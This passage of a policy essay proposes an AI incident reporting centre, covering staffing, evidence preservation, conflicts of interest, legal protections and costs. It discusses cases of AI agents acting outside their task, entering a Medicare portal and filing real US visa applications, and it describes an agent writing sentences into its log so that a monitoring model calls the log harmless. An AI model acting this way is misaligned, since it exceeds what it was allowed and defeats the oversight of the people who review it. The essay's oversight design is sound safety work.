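| Agent transcripts and logs | Reconstruct what an agent did, and notice where its account differs from the system's records | Find an action that the agent's summary leaves out |
| Security | Judge whether an agent still has access, and which passwords or keys need changing | Timed exercise on a simulated break-in |
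| The affected sector | Ask a hospital or bank the right questions and reach the right person there | Write five questions for a specialist, who marks them |
| Evidence | Tell a developer what to preserve, and keep copies unaltered | Write a preservation request within 30 minutes |
| Conflicts of interest | Recognise reports that she must not judge | Decide ten short cases |

The preservation request matters most in the first hours, because a developer may innocently delete or overwrite files. National Law Review's list of what companies should keep under the federal practices includes the model's weights, copies saved during training, network logs and records of actions that the agent tried but the system refused. Refused actions are easy to overlook because they had no effect, but records of them may be the only evidence of a near miss.

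Candidates should also screen old reports with known answers. A test that reliably separates good screeners from weak ones needs about 60 serious reports, which are hard to find for AI. The public record contains roughly 30 disclosed cases, or more than 80 by the Mitiga executive's tally, and any good candidate will have read about the famous ones. To build the test, the centre could change the details of real cases, ask developers for unpublished near misses and run agents in a sealed test system to produce new transcripts with known failures. It can start with 20 serious reports and retest each reviewer as its collection grows.

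Conflict rules must be stricter than a one-year ban because former employees often hold shares. A reviewer shouldn't judge reports about a company that has employed her in the past two years, or about any company in which she or her partner has a financial interest. While she holds shares in a company, she shouldn't judge reports about its direct competitors either, since bad news about them could make her money. The rota must take these conflicts into account, because if the duty reviewer and her deputy both came from OpenAI, an urgent report about OpenAI at 3am would have to go straight to the head of the centre.

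The strictest rule would be to hire nobody from the AI companies. That would remove many conflicts of interest, but it would also exclude much of the knowledge of how these systems fail. A developer's engineers could still explain a log without judging the report, much as the NTSB lets manufacturers and other outside parties contribute to its investigations.

### The Services Australia notice

If the centre had existed in 2026 and OpenAI had been legally required to report to it, notice of the Medicare incident would have been due by 13 August, because OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by the 12th. That was four weeks before the company wrote to Services Australia. The form's question about entering someone else's system would have alerted the duty reviewer, who would have phoned the agency's 24-hour security centre. The agency could then have closed the portal in August.

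The design would not have helped in the weeks before OpenAI noticed the incident. Someone at Services Australia might have found the intrusion in the agency's logs and reported it through the public reporting route, but they would have had to recognise unusual traffic on a site that publishes statistics.

OpenAI might also have argued on 12 August that it was still checking the facts, so the duty starts when a company realises that its model *may* have acted outside its task. A lawyer could still dispute when that was, so the regulator would need the dates on OpenAI's internal records.

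If the centre were American, it would have had to find the right person in Australia. Its list of foreign contacts could have been out of date, like the NRC's list of diesel specialists, unless someone had called the numbers recently. The reviewers could also have misjudged the report, because the portal held no patients' records and two people reading the same short notice might both have called it minor. The centre could have made sure a named official in Canberra took responsibility, but it could not have made the agency's staff work through the weekend.

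### A near miss with a visa form

In the real visa case, the applications reached the State Department, so the case counts as an incident. Suppose instead that in May a model fails to load the practice form, finds the real one and fills it in, but a network filter blocks the submission. An engineer sees the blocked request the next morning. Her manager calls it a glitch, so she reports the request confidentially.

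The first reader used to work in computer security. He notes that the filter did its job and marks the report as ordinary, needing no analysis. The second reader, a former air accident investigator, asks what would have happened without the filter. She recommends a full analysis, and because the readers disagree, the report gets one. The analyst finds that other companies run similar tests with live internet access. In June the centre asks every developer to check whether its test agents can submit forms to real websites.

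In the real case, Anthropic's models filed one application in May and 19 in August, according to State Department figures that PJ Media reports. (PJ Media dates the August applications to 2025, but HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts both months in 2026.) After the applications came to light, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour. If such a warning had led Anthropic to do this in June, it would probably have prevented the false tip in July and the 19 applications in August.

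But the near miss would have gone unreported if the engineer hadn't looked at the log that morning. Companies have little reason to look at requests that a filter has already blocked. Anthropic found most of its cases through a review of transcripts that began only in July and initially focused on cybersecurity tests.

Confidentiality could also fail more easily than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly into the same airport, but perhaps four people worked on this test, so if the analyst asks Anthropic for that day's log, the manager will guess who complained. The analyst should request several months of logs from similar tests, preferably from more than one company, even though this takes longer. Developers could refuse to provide the logs, because the centre can't compel them. Any developer that received the June warning might also have decided that its own filter was good enough.

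### Cost, recruitment, lawsuits and AI readers

If each of the nine staff costs $250,000 a year including overheads, and the centre spends another $750,000 on secure computers, specialists and tests, it will cost $3 million a year, or $2,500 per report. That is more than three times what NASA pays for a railway report, mostly because the AI centre would analyse its reports in more depth and keep someone on call at night.

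A smaller centre wouldn't save much money, because it would still need about five people for the rota. It could manage with fewer if an existing round-the-clock cybersecurity centre answered its telephone and woke a reviewer when necessary. The bigger financial risk is that few companies take part, as in rail. The government should say in advance what would count as failure, such as fewer than 100 reports of previously unknown incidents in two years, and be prepared to close the centre or change its rules if it fails.

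AI companies can outbid a public agency for almost anyone they want, but the centre needs only seven people, and most of the posts suit security responders and accident investigators, whom AI companies compete for less. The centre could also borrow engineers from universities or government testing centres for two years at a time. These engineers would leave just as they became useful, so the centre should stagger their start dates and keep a core of permanent staff.

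Companies' fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Physicians might not do what they said, but company lawyers are probably at least as cautious. Lawyers writing in National Law Review already advise companies to have a lawyer direct incident investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal protections. This is sensible advice for a client, but it could keep the most useful facts out of a report.

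The centre could follow the FAA's rule and protect the report but not the conduct it describes. The regulator could not use a timely, honest report as evidence against the company that sent it, but it could still prove a violation from logs or witnesses. Victims could still sue. A company that reported late or left out important facts would lose the protection. Employees would need a law that bans retaliation and overrides any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting. Critics could reasonably say that these rules are still too lenient on rich companies. A pilot would show whether the reports were useful enough to justify that leniency.

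The last objection is that people will end up using AI to judge reports about AI. Screening doesn't require AI, because two people can read every report if 100 arrive each month. But transcripts can be too long for people to read in every case. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and a small random sample would probably miss the few messages that matter.

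Analysts will therefore need software to search transcripts, and two precautions from the federal practices would be useful. The first is that companies should have people verify the key facts, and should also cross-check them using models from a different family than the model that caused the incident. The second is to treat an agent's output as potentially containing an attack on whatever monitors it. For example, an agent could write a sentence into its log that causes another model to describe the log as harmless. The centre can test for this by planting such sentences in old transcripts and counting how often they mislead its software.

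If the centre used another company's model, it would be sending one developer's confidential logs to a competitor. It could avoid this by running openly available models on its own computers, although they may be less capable. Whichever model it chooses, the software should only point analysts to passages in the original log, and a person should decide whether to close the report.
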